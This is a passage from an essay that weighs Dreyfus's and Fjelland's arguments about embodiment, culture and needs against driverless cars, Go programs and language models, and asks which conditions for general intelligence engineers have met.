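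They add that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. A single human driver's mistake does not normally take thousands of others off the road, but there is good reason to treat a fleet differently, because its cars run the same software. If 1,000 human drivers meet the same strange situation and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, about 100 will. If 1,000 identical cars meet it under identical conditions, either all of them will get it wrong or none will. Even if both groups make the same number of mistakes in the long run, the cars' mistakes will be clustered.

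Repairs also reach every car at once, whereas each new human driver has to learn from the beginning. A repair's value depends on how far it generalises, and KataGo's repairs left it still vulnerable to slightly different rings of stones. Traffic has no attacker searching for weaknesses, so a repair that covers the common versions of a problem may do more good on the road than in Go.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

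Chen and colleagues consider some language models generally intelligent even though the models have no bodies, so on their view general intelligence does not require a body. One argument for this is that someone who has barely been able to move since birth can still become a good historian or judge by listening, reading and asking questions, and nobody would call her less intelligent because she cannot play table tennis.

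Dreyfus's followers can accept the example and keep most of their case. The paralysed judge gets hungry, feels pain and wants company, and other people brought her up. Her life shows that intelligence needs little movement, but it leaves open whether intelligence requires having needs and a culture. Language models are a better test because they lack a body and needs. They can draft a letter of condolence and find errors in a contract, and on Fjelland's account they should fail at anything that depends on knowing how people live. Their failures are uneven and hard to predict, as the changed puzzles and the causal questions showed. But the tests so far, including the Turing test, do not show that the models fail more often when the subject is hunger, pain or childhood.

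A body could still be useful without being necessary. It gives an agent varied cases, including the results of its own mistakes, and lets it intervene. Agents that could intervene described causes better than agents that only watched. Engineers can also supply varied cases and the chance to intervene with a simulator, a laboratory or a fleet of taxis.

### How much of a culture text can carry

Fjelland takes from Heidegger the claim that we can have a concept of a hammer or a chair only because we grow up in a culture where people use them. Coeckelbergh explains how Dreyfus applied this idea to money. Someone who grew up with banknotes sees one as valuable without thinking that the paper counts as money. Babies begin to pick up the style of their culture before they can talk, and Dreyfus held that this cultural background consists of practices, not stored descriptions.

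The reply is that people who grew up in a culture have written an enormous amount about it. Novels, advice columns and complaints about neighbours record when people are embarrassed, what they consider rude and how long they stay angry. A model has to be sensitive to these things to predict such text well. GPT-4.5 could play a quiet 19-year-old convincingly, although it had not grown up in any culture.

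Dreyfus had a possible answer in Wittgenstein's remark that the most important aspects of things are hidden "because of their simplicity and familiarity". People seldom write down what everyone knows, so text may contain the least information where the background matters most. Almost nobody writes that guests leave a party through the door. But a writer would present a guest leaving through the wall as surprising, and a model can learn from the absence of surprise in all the other stories. Text is a poorer source for learning how firmly to grip an egg, or how close to stand to a stranger in a lift, because people who do these things well cannot say exactly what they do. Video and recordings of movement may supply some of this.

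Growing up in a culture also includes being corrected, trusted and blamed by people one will keep dealing with. Text contains accounts of this, but a model does not go through it. It is unclear whether that affects what a system can do. Researchers could investigate this by comparing a model's behaviour with that of people who know a culture only from reading, such as a student who has studied Japan for years without going there. She would make mistakes in Tokyo, though far fewer than someone who had read nothing, and unlike the model she would have had a human childhood.

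### A system with nothing at stake

The strongest part of Dreyfus's case is his argument that relevance depends on needs. Any fact can be relevant to some purpose. The weight of the pieces never matters to a chess player, for example, but it may matter to someone who manufactures chess sets. Facts therefore become relevant only through purposes, and Dreyfus traced human purposes back to needs. He thought a Martian on Earth who shared no human purposes would have no hope of sorting what matters from what does not. On this view a computer is in the same position, because nothing is at stake for it and so it has no reason of its own to find one thing more relevant than another.

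Dreyfus objected that a program given a list of goals has to consult it at set intervals, whereas a person's concerns shape everything she notices. He also thought human needs were too indefinite to list. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and much else in his life changes its meaning.

His point about consulting a list no longer applies to trained networks. Training adjusts all the weights towards the objective, so the objective affects every response without the network having to look it up. His point about love still applies. A developer can change what a network is trained to do, but networks do not ordinarily discover that they wanted something else all along.

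It is less clear that a machine needs purposes of its own. A human chauffeur drives where someone else wants to go, and a good one notices whatever matters to the passenger. Waymo's cars respond to children in the road because engineers decided that children matter, and a child is just as safe as if the car itself cared. A machine can act on other people's purposes as long as those people have foreseen what will matter.

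A driverless car's training may not be enough when its goal needs to change. Suppose a passenger collapses on the back seat. A human taxi driver would go to a hospital instead, without being told to. A car that had learned only to reach the destination safely would carry on. Its engineers could add a detector for collapsed passengers, but that would not cover a passenger who is being kidnapped or one who has left a baby on the pavement. A car controlled partly by a language model might do better, because people have written a great deal about what to do in emergencies. Researchers could test this version of Fjelland's claim by staging emergencies that the developers had not prepared for and counting how often the car abandons its original goal when it should. They should also count false alarms, such as taking a sleeping passenger to a hospital.

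### Which conditions engineers have met

Engineers have met the condition of sensing and moving, at least for driving on mapped city streets. They have also built systems that learn from the results of their own acts, though mostly in training. A finished model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, whereas an animal such as a rabbit keeps learning as it acts. A fleet of driverless cars improves when its developers release new software.

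Developers have partly met the condition about culture by training models on the records of many cultures. Nobody has raised a machine from infancy in a family, and few developers see a reason to try when training on text is so much cheaper.

Developers have hardly tried to meet the condition that a machine has needs. Cog was supposed to protect and regulate itself, but the project never got that far. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low has something like hunger, although an engineer chose the threshold and nothing bad happens to the robot if it runs down. Developers of commercial systems also have a reason not to go further. A driverless taxi that cared about its own survival would sometimes have to choose between damage to itself and injury to a cyclist, so passengers and cyclists are better off if it has no such concern.
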